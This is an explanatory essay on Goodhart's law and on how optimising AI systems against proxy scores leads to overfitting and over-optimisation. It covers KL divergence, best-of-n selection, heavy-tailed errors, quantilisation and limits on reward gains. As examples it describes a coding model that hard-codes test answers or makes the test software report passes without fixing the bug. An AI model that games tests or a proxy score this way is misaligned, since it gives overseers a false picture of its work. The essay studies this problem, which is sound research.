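# Does more optimisation pressure yield more insight? Overfitting to proxy objectives in capable AI systems

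## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Engineers build modern AI systems by adjusting them to score well on something measurable, such as how accurately they predict the next word of a text, how many software tests their code passes, or how highly people rate their answers. These scores only approximate what the engineers want. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The worry is that an AI system that keeps getting better at raising a fixed score will at some point stop learning about the task and start raising the score in ways that don't improve its work on the task. There is good reason to doubt this, since larger models, longer training and more extensive search have repeatedly produced more knowledgeable and capable systems.

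### A bug and a test suite

Suppose a program computes the number of days between two dates, but gets it wrong whenever a leap day falls in between. A company gives a coding model the program and twenty tests, each a pair of dates with the correct answer. The model could pass every test by repairing the leap-year rule, or by adding twenty lines of code that recognise the twenty pairs and return stored answers.

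The company wants a program that is right for any two dates. This is the true objective, meaning what the designer actually wants, which usually nobody can measure in full. The share of tests passed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. If the company also uses the test results to make the model more likely to produce edits like the successful ones, the results become a training signal, meaning data or scores used to adjust a system. A signal is fixed when no new information about the true objective is added to it. Here the signal stays fixed as long as nobody adds to the twenty tests.

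Overfitting means doing better on the signal used for fitting than on new cases of the same kind. The program with the stored answers scores twenty out of twenty and still fails on a new pair of dates with a leap day between them, but it is no worse than it was before. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. The company would reach this stage if the model, trying to get from nineteen passes to twenty, rewrote a shared date routine so that it passed the last test but began giving wrong answers for a thousand ordinary date pairs.

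The tests can mislead the company in two ways. The first is sampling error, which arises because the signal is a finite or noisy sample of the right target. All twenty answers may be correct but too few to determine the rule, in which case more tests will shrink the error. The second is specification error, which remains even with unlimited data because the signal measures the wrong thing. For example, the tests might check only that the program returns some number without crashing. The usual precaution in machine learning is to hold back some cases during training and check the system on them afterwards. This works well against sampling error but does nothing about specification error if the held-back cases use the same wrong measure.

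A small example from the discussion of *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows specification error on its own, with no noise or shortage of data. A designer wants to maximise x + y subject to x² + y² = 2. The best choice is x = y = 1, for a total of 2. But y is hard to measure, so the designer uses x alone as the proxy. Fully optimising x gives x = √2 and y = 0, for a total of about 1.41.

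Increasing x raises the total at first, then lowers it. If the designer starts at x = 0, where y is √2, the total is also 1.41. It rises to about 1.82 at x = 0.5 and reaches its maximum at x = 1. By x = 1.3 it has fallen to about 1.86, and at the end point it is back to 1.41. The post illustrates this with a nail factory. If the workers are needlessly perfectionist, managers who push for a higher nail count help everyone until the nails start getting worse faster than their number grows.

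### Measuring the pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a procedure pushes a system towards high proxy scores. Training applies this pressure by adjusting the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Selection leaves the system unchanged and keeps its highest-scoring outputs, as when a company asks for fifty edits and ships the one that passes the most tests. Choosing among fifty finished models by their test scores is also selection. Search uses scores along the way to decide where to look next, as a chess program does when it follows up promising moves and drops the rest.

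To compare a week of training with a choice among fifty outputs, one needs a common scale. Researchers often use the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, which measures how far the outputs of the optimised system have moved from those of its starting point. For each possible output x, take the probability q(x) under the optimised system and the probability p(x) under the original one. Then average the logarithm of their ratio over the outputs of the optimised system:

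KL = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

The measure is in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero for a system whose behaviour has not changed. If a system used to give an answer once in a thousand tries and now always gives it, the measure is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

For the simplest kind of selection there is an exact formula. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and its divergence from the original system is

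KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short. Rank every possible output by its proxy score and write its rank as a fraction u between 0 and 1, so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The winner of n draws lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws could be the winner and the other n − 1 must then fall below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, taken over winners. This comes to log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u among winners is −1/n. (All this assumes that no two outputs tie. With ties the formula overstates the distance.)

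At n = 10 the formula gives about 1.4 nats, at n = 1,000 about 5.9, and at n = 60,000 about 10. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples, so reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion. Training does not have this sampling requirement, which is one reason to expect the more extreme forms of over-optimisation there. The formula does not include the quality of the proxy, so ten nats of pressure towards an excellent score and ten nats towards a terrible one count as the same distance. Two systems equally far from their starting point may also have moved in different directions. KL divergence therefore measures how much pressure was applied, and whether that pressure improved the system has to be measured separately.

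### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law dates from 1975, when the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a speech titled "Problems of Monetary Management" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, as Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts. Central banks had begun to set targets for money supply growth, relying on statistical relationships that had held in earlier years. Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He called this a "humorous, throwaway line" in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018).

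The joke was based on a real observation. According to the same account, anyone would have expected the old relationships to loosen somewhat in the early 1970s, given the oil shock, the inflation and the boom and bust in property, but it was remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. Comparing targeted and untargeted measures in the same turbulent years gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but this is still only an impression from one episode in monetary history.

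The economist Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argued that the regularities the law describes are genuine, not coincidences in the data, but that they depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The same is true of test scores. Among programmers who were trying to fix the bug anyway, passing the tests correlates with having fixed it. The correlation holds because of how those programmers work, and a system trained directly on the test results need not work that way.

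The version that most people quote came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies what happens to the underlying goal. As pressure on a proxy increases, the true objective may keep rising, perhaps more slowly than the proxy, or it may stall or fall. The measure can become less reliable in all three cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) made part of this precise by separating a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is counter-productive. They proved that the outcome depends on how the discrepancies between goal and measure are distributed, especially on how often very large ones occur. Other theorists classify Goodhart effects by mechanism and count at least four.

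### What would count as insight

Insight means knowledge that holds on cases outside the signal, survives changed conditions and can be reused. A high score on the signal itself is weak evidence of insight, as the stored answers show. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers of science have argued about a related question, whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating one its author already knew. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought that such successes mainly impressed the ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) covers the debate from then to the present.

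The contribution most relevant to machine learning is Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), which centres on overfitting. They imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory on the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes a theory. Real data contain noise, so even a good theory will not fit them perfectly, and a theory that fits too well has probably fitted the noise as well. Annie's theory may have this problem, but Penny's success on data she had not used is some assurance that hers does not.

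Hitchcock and Sober argued that a theory's track record of predictions matters when we do not know how somebody built the theory, or cannot inspect it. If Penny and Annie arrive at the same theory, how they got there makes no difference. It also makes no difference if we can compute an estimate of each theory's future accuracy. Hitchcock and Sober used an estimate from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which takes the log probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve and subtracts k, the number of adjustable parameters. A more flexible model can fit almost anything, so it gets a larger penalty. They hypothesised that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

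A system that has learned everything from a fixed signal can still have insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo in which someone calculates a class's mean test score from the students' own scores. The resulting claim is bound to fit the data, and it is also true. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argued that accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction, since data that a scientist had to build a theory around are less likely to be data that somebody manipulated or made up to suit the theory. This point applies to AI in one respect, since success on "new" cases is only weak evidence of insight if the cases or their answers had leaked into the training data.

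A first test of insight, then, is performance on new cases, such as pairs of dates that the repaired program has not yet been given. A harder test changes the conditions, for example by using dates two centuries ahead. We can expect a leap-year rule to hold there because the same rule determines every answer. Twenty stored answers give us no such expectation, because they are like a list of coin tosses. Someone who has watched 99 tosses may recite the results perfectly, but that gives us no reason to believe their forecast that the hundredth will be heads, since confirming one item on the list does not support the others.

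The last test is whether other people can reuse what the model found. If another programmer can take the rule from the repaired program and use it in a payroll system, the model has produced more than a score. This test is the most demanding of the three. It is also the least clear-cut, because a system might have learned something useful that nobody has yet found a way to extract.

None of the three asks whether the knowledge serves the designer's purpose. A burglar's knowledge of locks would pass all of them.

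### The argument from a fixed signal

The clearest statement of the worry is an essay of 2022 by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. His starting point was his own trade. Someone who builds an image classifier wants it to label new pictures correctly. During training, the builder has to use a different set of pictures, and also a smoother quantity than accuracy, since the standard training methods cannot raise accuracy directly. So the proxy differs from the goal twice over, in the data and in the measure. At first both improve together. Then the similarity between them runs out, and only the proxy improves. One can set out the reasoning as four premises:

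1. The training signal is fixed, and it matches the true objective imperfectly.
2. Optimisation uses up the agreement between the signal and the objective first.
3. A stronger optimiser then gains mainly from the disagreement between them.
4. Nothing in the signal reveals the change, because the score goes on rising.

If all four hold, there is a point beyond which more pressure yields overfitting and no further insight.

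The two-variable example shows why premise 2 is plausible. Near x = 0, a small increase in x barely lowers y, so the proxy and the total rise together. At x = 1, a further small increase in x lowers y by the same amount, and beyond that point it lowers y by more. But the agreement doesn't always come first. The coding model may well find it easier to store twenty answers than to learn the leap-year rule, and then the disagreement comes first. With a million varied tests, the rule is much easier to learn than the answers are to store, and the agreement may last for a very long time. How long it lasts depends on the signal and the kind of system being trained, and the premises specify neither.

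The four premises also don't establish the most alarming conclusion. Sohl-Dickstein claimed that strong optimisation of a proxy eventually makes the true objective much worse than if nobody had optimised at all, and he called this the strong version of Goodhart's law. He said that it does not follow from plain overfitting. Overfitting means that the proxy does better than the goal, and the gap can grow while the goal stays the same. The true objective declines only if improving the proxy harms it. This happens in the two-variable example, because the constraint means that every bit of extra x is taken from y. Storing the twenty answers does no such harm, though it leaves the company wrongly believing it has fixed the problem.

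Sohl-Dickstein supported the stronger claim largely with professional experience, a toy demonstration and a list of social examples that he himself described as possibly facile. The first example was schools that teach to the test. He also granted a large exception for very large models, which often fit their training data completely without doing worse on new data, and he illustrated this with a small curve-fitting example. He wrote that simply increasing capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, although he thought it a terrible way to repair human institutions.

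His other remedies show where the argument is weakest in practice. Collecting training cases that look more like the situations of eventual use addresses premise 1. Penalties for extreme solutions and noise injected during training weaken premise 3, since they make the disagreement harder to exploit. Early stopping addresses premise 4. The engineer watches a separate measure and halts training when that measure starts to get worse, regardless of the training score. Sohl-Dickstein rated early stopping the most effective single tool against catastrophic overfitting. However, it requires a separate measure that is closer to the true objective than the signal is, and with specification error such a measure may not be available.

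### The case for more pressure

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which describes a pattern that recurred across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while and then plateaus, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed some twenty years later, through search and self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.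 Sutton argues that the two methods that seem to scale without limit are search and learning, both of which are forms of optimisation pressure.

Sutton did not discuss proxies. His history is mainly evidence against premise 2, because in all four fields the signal and the objective stayed in useful agreement for longer than the experts expected. However, in chess and Go both the signal and the objective are winning, so there is almost no specification error, and self-play supplies an endless stream of new positions. A speech recogniser's errors on transcribed recordings are also close to what its users care about. Premise 1 is therefore false or nearly false in these cases, and the rest of the argument does not apply to them. They do refute the crude version of the worry, that optimisation pressure by itself causes overfitting.

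Two years later Sutton co-authored *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a bolder thesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving a single end, the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. Its main example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero learned all of these from the one signal. It also found new opening sequences and learned to balance influence and territory in a way that no one had managed to formalise.

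They also claimed that the choice of reward may hardly matter, which challenges premise 3. For example, an agent might receive a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. In a world as complex as the natural one, pursuing this reward well might require the agent to recognise and handle pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones. Later, it might have to persuade people to help, invent quarrying technology or found a company. On this view, optimising even a silly reward hard enough would require nearly every ability that optimising a sensible one would.

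Premise 1 is also open to challenge, because such an agent keeps acting instead of learning from a fixed set of examples, and the results expose gaps in its knowledge. Its reward may also come from people who give feedback as it acts, which adds new information about the true objective. Silver and colleagues conceded much of the argument for cases where the data are fixed. They wrote that learning from a fixed data set may suffice only for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

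Critics found the thesis too loose to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it was almost meaningless, and criticised the paper for repeating its claim instead of offering specific evidence. That is a little harsh, since the paper cites AlphaZero, programs that play Atari games and robots that learn to grip objects. But Silver and colleagues described these settings as far narrower than the environments of natural intelligence, and they did not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) disputed the idea that a single-number reward is sufficient.

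The pebble collector also illustrates how an agent can gain insight without giving its designer what they want. Suppose the pebbles were a proxy, and the designer had only wanted a tidy beach. The agent's knowledge of tides and markets would pass every test of insight, because it would hold on new cases and under changed conditions, and other people could use it. But the agent would have turned the beach into a quarry. The same can happen on a small scale with the coding model, which might study how the test software works and find a way to make it report twenty passes. The model would have learned something true and reusable about the test software, but the program would still miscount the days.

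## When does selecting hard on an imperfect measure do harm?

The pebble collector ruins the beach because taking each extra pebble damages something that nobody measured. Proxies can also fail more mildly, so that hard selection disappoints people but doesn't harm them. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures into four mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates one of them with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The same example can illustrate all four.

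Tall players are better on average, but height and skill correlate imperfectly, so a team that picks the tallest candidates gets good players, though not as good as their height would suggest. This is *regressional* Goodhart. *Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. *Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as a coach would by giving every player thick-soled shoes. If candidates learn the rule and overstate their height, the failure is *adversarial*, because they are manipulating the measure for their own ends.

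*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, gives an example of the causal mechanism in language models. Longer answers may be better on average, simply because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model, which is trained on human or machine judgements to score outputs, may then learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for those scores yields longer answers that are no better. The models in the experiments were too weak to manipulate a score on purpose, so Gao and his co-authors did not expect the results to capture the adversarial mechanism and warned against extrapolating from them.

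An engineer needs a model of the error to work out how much optimisation pressure is too much, and the list of mechanisms doesn't provide one. The regressional case has the simplest model.

### When the error is ordinary noise

Let V be the true value of an option and U = V + X its proxy score, where X is an error. Assume that V and X are independent, normally distributed and centred at zero. We know an option's score and want its expected true value.

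Split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = kU + R, and choose k so that R is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because the independent error contributes nothing to it. The variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). So k has to be the ratio of the two. V and X are independent normal variables, so R is then fully independent of U. Knowing the score tells us nothing about R, which averages zero, and we get

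expected value = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the value and the noise have equal variance, the ratio is one half. An option that scores 4 then has an expected value of 2, so anyone who takes the score at face value should expect to be disappointed. But an option that scores 6 has an expected value of 3, so selecting harder still helps. If the noise has nine times the variance of the value, an option that scores 4 has an expected value of only 0.4, which is a small gain for the effort of selecting, but still a gain.

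Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average. For example, if three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation one, the highest estimate averages about 0.85. The remedy is to shrink every estimate by the ratio above before comparing them. This can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. If true values have variance 1, a score of 5 with error variance 4 shrinks to 1, while a score of 4 with error variance 1 shrinks to 2, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

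Independence is a strong assumption, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped it in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, while keeping the normal distributions. If c is the covariance between value and error, the ratio becomes (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c). With Var(V) = 2 and Var(X) = 1, it is 0.67 when c is zero, 0.75 when c is −0.5 and about 0.63 when c is 0.5. They assumed that value varies more than error, which keeps the ratio positive. Without that assumption the ratio can be negative, but then the proxy correlated negatively with value from the start and should not have been used. So in the normal case a proxy that helps under light selection helps under any amount of it, and the rise and fall that define over-optimisation can't occur.

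Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that as the selection threshold rises, the correlation between score and value among the options that clear it goes to zero. These options' scores bunch just above the threshold, while their true values stay about as spread out as before. An admissions office that looked only at the students it had admitted might conclude that its entrance exam was worthless, even though the exam had helped it choose good students. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law because the value keeps rising throughout.

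### When the error has heavy tails

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, builds on the fact that extremes become rare unusually fast in a normal distribution. Fewer than 1% of draws that land at least four standard deviations above the mean land at least five above it. Because an extreme in either value or error is so improbable, a very high score usually combines a moderate value with a moderate error. If value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a value of zero and an error of 10.

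A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a standard example. If the value is still normal but the density of large errors falls off only as 1/x⁴, the comparison reverses. A value of 0 with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times likelier than a value of 5 with an error of 5.

Thomas and Kwa's main result assumes that value and error are independent, and that the error's tail is heavier than the value's by more than a linear factor. As the threshold for the proxy rises, the expected value of the selected options may improve at first, but in the limit it falls back to the average over all options, because extreme scores come almost entirely from error. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential, and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound.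 When the error is independent, selecting on the proxy is never worse than choosing at random, so it can't produce the outcome that Sohl-Dickstein feared, in which strong optimisation ends up much worse than none.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several combinations of value and error distributions. When the value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected value climbs to a plateau as selection gets stricter, which is their weak Goodhart's law. When the error instead follows a power law (a density that falls off as a fixed power of x), the expected value climbs, then drops sharply. From this case they drew a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If proxy and goal correlate at 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% is already risky, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

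These alarming figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In one example where the goal also followed a power law, the same rule would have put the start of the decline at about the top 1 in 256, but it actually began near the top 1 in 4 million.

Hard selection can do much more harm when the distribution of the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet hard selection drives the expected goal to minus infinity. In their case, the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they get the most extreme scores. Selection can also fail when the errors have light tails. Suppose a test scores very good and very bad options perfectly but makes large, unbiased, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre options that happened to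 get large positive errors.

### Does staying close to the starting point help?

Developers often train a language model against a reward model while penalising KL divergence from the original model, hoping that a model that stays close to the original cannot exploit the score much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this reasoning does not hold when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. If the original model's scores have a heavy tail, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its true value stays close to the original's.

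The construction takes all outputs that score above some high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, leaving the rest nearly unchanged. These outputs score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much likelier the outputs have become, and for a heavy tail this product goes to zero as t grows. Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. To add 10 points to the average with t = 10,000, the system has to give an extreme output once in a thousand tries, and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. With t at one million, the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Almost all of the system's answers are the same as before, and none of the gain comes from better work.

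This proves that such systems exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during training. They also proved that when errors are independent and light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the true value rise without limit.

To find out which case real reward models resemble, the researchers tested two open ones, a small model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for inputs that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than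 0.03. These results are consistent with light tails, but the evidence is limited because the search covered a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Light-tailed errors would rule out over-optimisation if they were also independent of value, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured over-optimisation in language models. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that errors depend on value, perhaps because outputs that artificially raise the score also have features that people dislike. If so, the shape of the tail matters less in practice than what a system has to sacrifice to raise the score.

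### What happens to the things nobody measures?

Trade-offs can do harm even when the measure has no noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which the designer wants more of. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes.

They proved that if optimisation converges, every attribute the measure omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the measure includes, so the optimisation would not yet have converged.

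Their example extends the two-variable case of x and y to a system that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best ranking has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. If the optimiser shifts resources evenly, the total first climbs to 20, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being both reach zero (assuming they can go no lower).

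Ending at the minimum is not necessarily disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either bad or requires more resources than are available. Under this condition, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually lowers the true objective below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

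In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to the condition. First, real attributes may have minimum values that prevent the damage. In his example, happiness x and beauty y are subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither can go below zero, and the proxy includes only happiness. Optimisation ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Someone who started at (3, 3) ends up worse off, but someone who started at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, even though the example satisfies compactness. Second, the condition is too strict because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible level, and proxies can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

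Neth proposed a replacement assumption, Actual Balance, which says that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that any achievable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Combined with the theorem about omitted attributes, this implies that optimising the proxy will eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can check it case by case. For example, if a university department maximises its number of publications, it seems that no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant. Neth also made clear that the result covers only the long run and implies nothing about how soon the decline starts.

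A reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* complained that the paper's model, read naturally, leaves no room for pure efficiency gains, such as a better design that improves one thing without worsening the others. This further limitation matters for systems that learn, because a system that discovers such designs could make everyone better off for a long time while neglecting what its proxy leaves out. The neglect would show up once these gains ran out.

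Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered remedies. If the system can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, gains in the proxy are real gains. If people also keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the attributes they care about most and least at the margin, the process converges on the best achievable state. Neth doubted that this is practical, because someone who could measure every attribute and its importance would hardly need a proxy.

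### Walls and corners

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used geometry to explain when such an agent starts to do worse at what its designer wants. They represented each possible behaviour as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Together, these points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the agent earns more reward the further it moves in that direction. The proxy and the true objective are two such directions, with an angle between them.

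As long as the agent is inside the solid and the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy direction also makes progress on the true objective. When the agent hits a wall, it can still raise the proxy by sliding along the wall, but that direction may point away from the true objective. Each further wall brings the same risk.

A two-dimensional example shows the whole process. Let the true objective be x and the proxy be x + y, so that the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Neither x nor y can be negative, and 2x + y can be at most 2. An agent that maximises the proxy from (0, 0) first moves diagonally until it reaches the boundary at (0.67, 0.67), which raises the true objective from 0 to 0.67. It then moves along the boundary to (0, 2), which raises the proxy from 1.33 to 2 but returns the true objective to 0.

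Karwowski and colleagues ran many small simulated tasks, including grids, decision trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies at varying angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. This percentage depends on how they generated the tasks and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often large AI systems would show the same pattern.

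The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop if the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ. At each stage, the designer computes how much the proxy improves per unit of distance moved, and stops the agent when this rate drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the flat example, this threshold is 1. The proxy gains about 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and only 0.45 on the slide along the wall, so the agent stops when it reaches the wall, where the true objective is 0.67. The best achievable value was 1, at the point (1, 0).

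That loss is typical. The rule prevented decline in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true objective within the angle θ might start to decline, even if the actual one would have kept improving. Unlike the early stopping that Sohl-Dickstein recommended, it doesn't require a second, better measure during training, but it does need a reliable bound on θ, which takes some knowledge of the true objective. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

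### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation pressure instead of looking for the right time to stop. The system starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the edits competent programmers would make to a faulty program. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

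The guarantee follows from a single observation. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each surviving action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. So for any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it was under the trusted distribution. Nobody has to describe the cost in advance or know how the proxy goes wrong. If one trusted action in a million is disastrous, a system that chooses from the top 1% will pick a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 tries. (Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q.)

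This is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. The heavy-tailed example above works by making certain rare outputs a billion times likelier, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. A quantiliser at q = 1% has a much larger divergence, log 100 or about 4.6 nats, but it can make no output more than a hundred times likelier.

In exchange, the designer gives up most of the potential benefit of extreme optimisation. A quantiliser never takes an action outside the trusted distribution, and it will almost never take a brilliant action that comes up once in a billion draws. Lowering q makes such actions more likely but loosens the bound at the same rate. At q = one in a million, the bound guarantees nothing about the disastrous action. The bound also weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions, since ten separate choices at q = 1% each loosen it by a factor of 100, or 10²⁰ in total.

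A limit on harm doesn't guarantee any benefit either. If one in a hundred of the programmers' edits stores the answers to the twenty tests, and only those edits pass all twenty, then a system that picks at random from the top 1% of edits will always pick one of them.

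## How much can a fixed signal teach, however hard it is optimised?

Picking at random from the top limits the damage a bad score can do. A separate question is how much a company can gain if it keeps optimising against a sound but limited score without collecting more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on that gain when the score comes from a set of comparisons, each recording which of two responses a judge preferred. Developers often use such comparisons to tune chat models.

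### A ceiling set by the data

Their model starts with a large stock of possible responses. Each has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any given response is a candidate answer to the current prompt with probability p, so p measures how much the answers to different prompts overlap. The developer has M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt that would come up. The original system picks among the candidates without knowing their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimised system may use the comparisons in any way at all, provided its average KL divergence from the original is at most K nats. Then

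gain over μ ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the amount of optimisation pressure allowed, and the logarithm depends on the amount of data. The smaller of the two sets the limit, and the proof treats them separately.

Suppose first that data are unlimited. The rewards of the original system's responses follow a bell curve around μ. To raise the average reward by g standard deviations, the optimised system has to favour responses that the original seldom picks. The smallest change that achieves this shifts the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape, which gives a KL divergence of g²/2 nats from the original system. If the divergence is limited to K nats, the average reward can therefore rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

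Now suppose that pressure is unlimited. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others earns μ on average, as before. Only compared responses that are also candidates for the current prompt can bring a gain, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a system that knew all their rewards exactly could do no better than take the best one, and the best of N normal draws averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of ignoring the data and earning μ.)

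If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.9σ, and a million allow about 5.4σ. A thousand times more data therefore raises the maximum gain by about 38%. More pressure on the same data doesn't raise it at all. With 1,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 7.6 nats of pressure, which best-of-n reaches at about 5,400 draws. Each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more pressure, or roughly twice as many draws. The maximum gain is lower when there is less overlap. With p = 0.01, 1,000 comparisons allow only about 2.5σ.

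The ceiling is generous because it is calculated for a system that learns the reward of every compared response exactly. Aouad and colleagues also showed how to get close to it. A developer with 1,000 comparisons can take 44 responses and compare every pair, which uses 946 comparisons and gives the full ranking. The best of the 44 is on average about 2.2σ above the mean. With a million comparisons, the developer can rank 1,414 responses, and the best is on average about 3.3σ above the mean. As data and budget grow, the ceiling is at most about √2 times what this design achieves. The ceiling is the same if the judge sometimes errs at random, but the developer then needs more comparisons to get near it.

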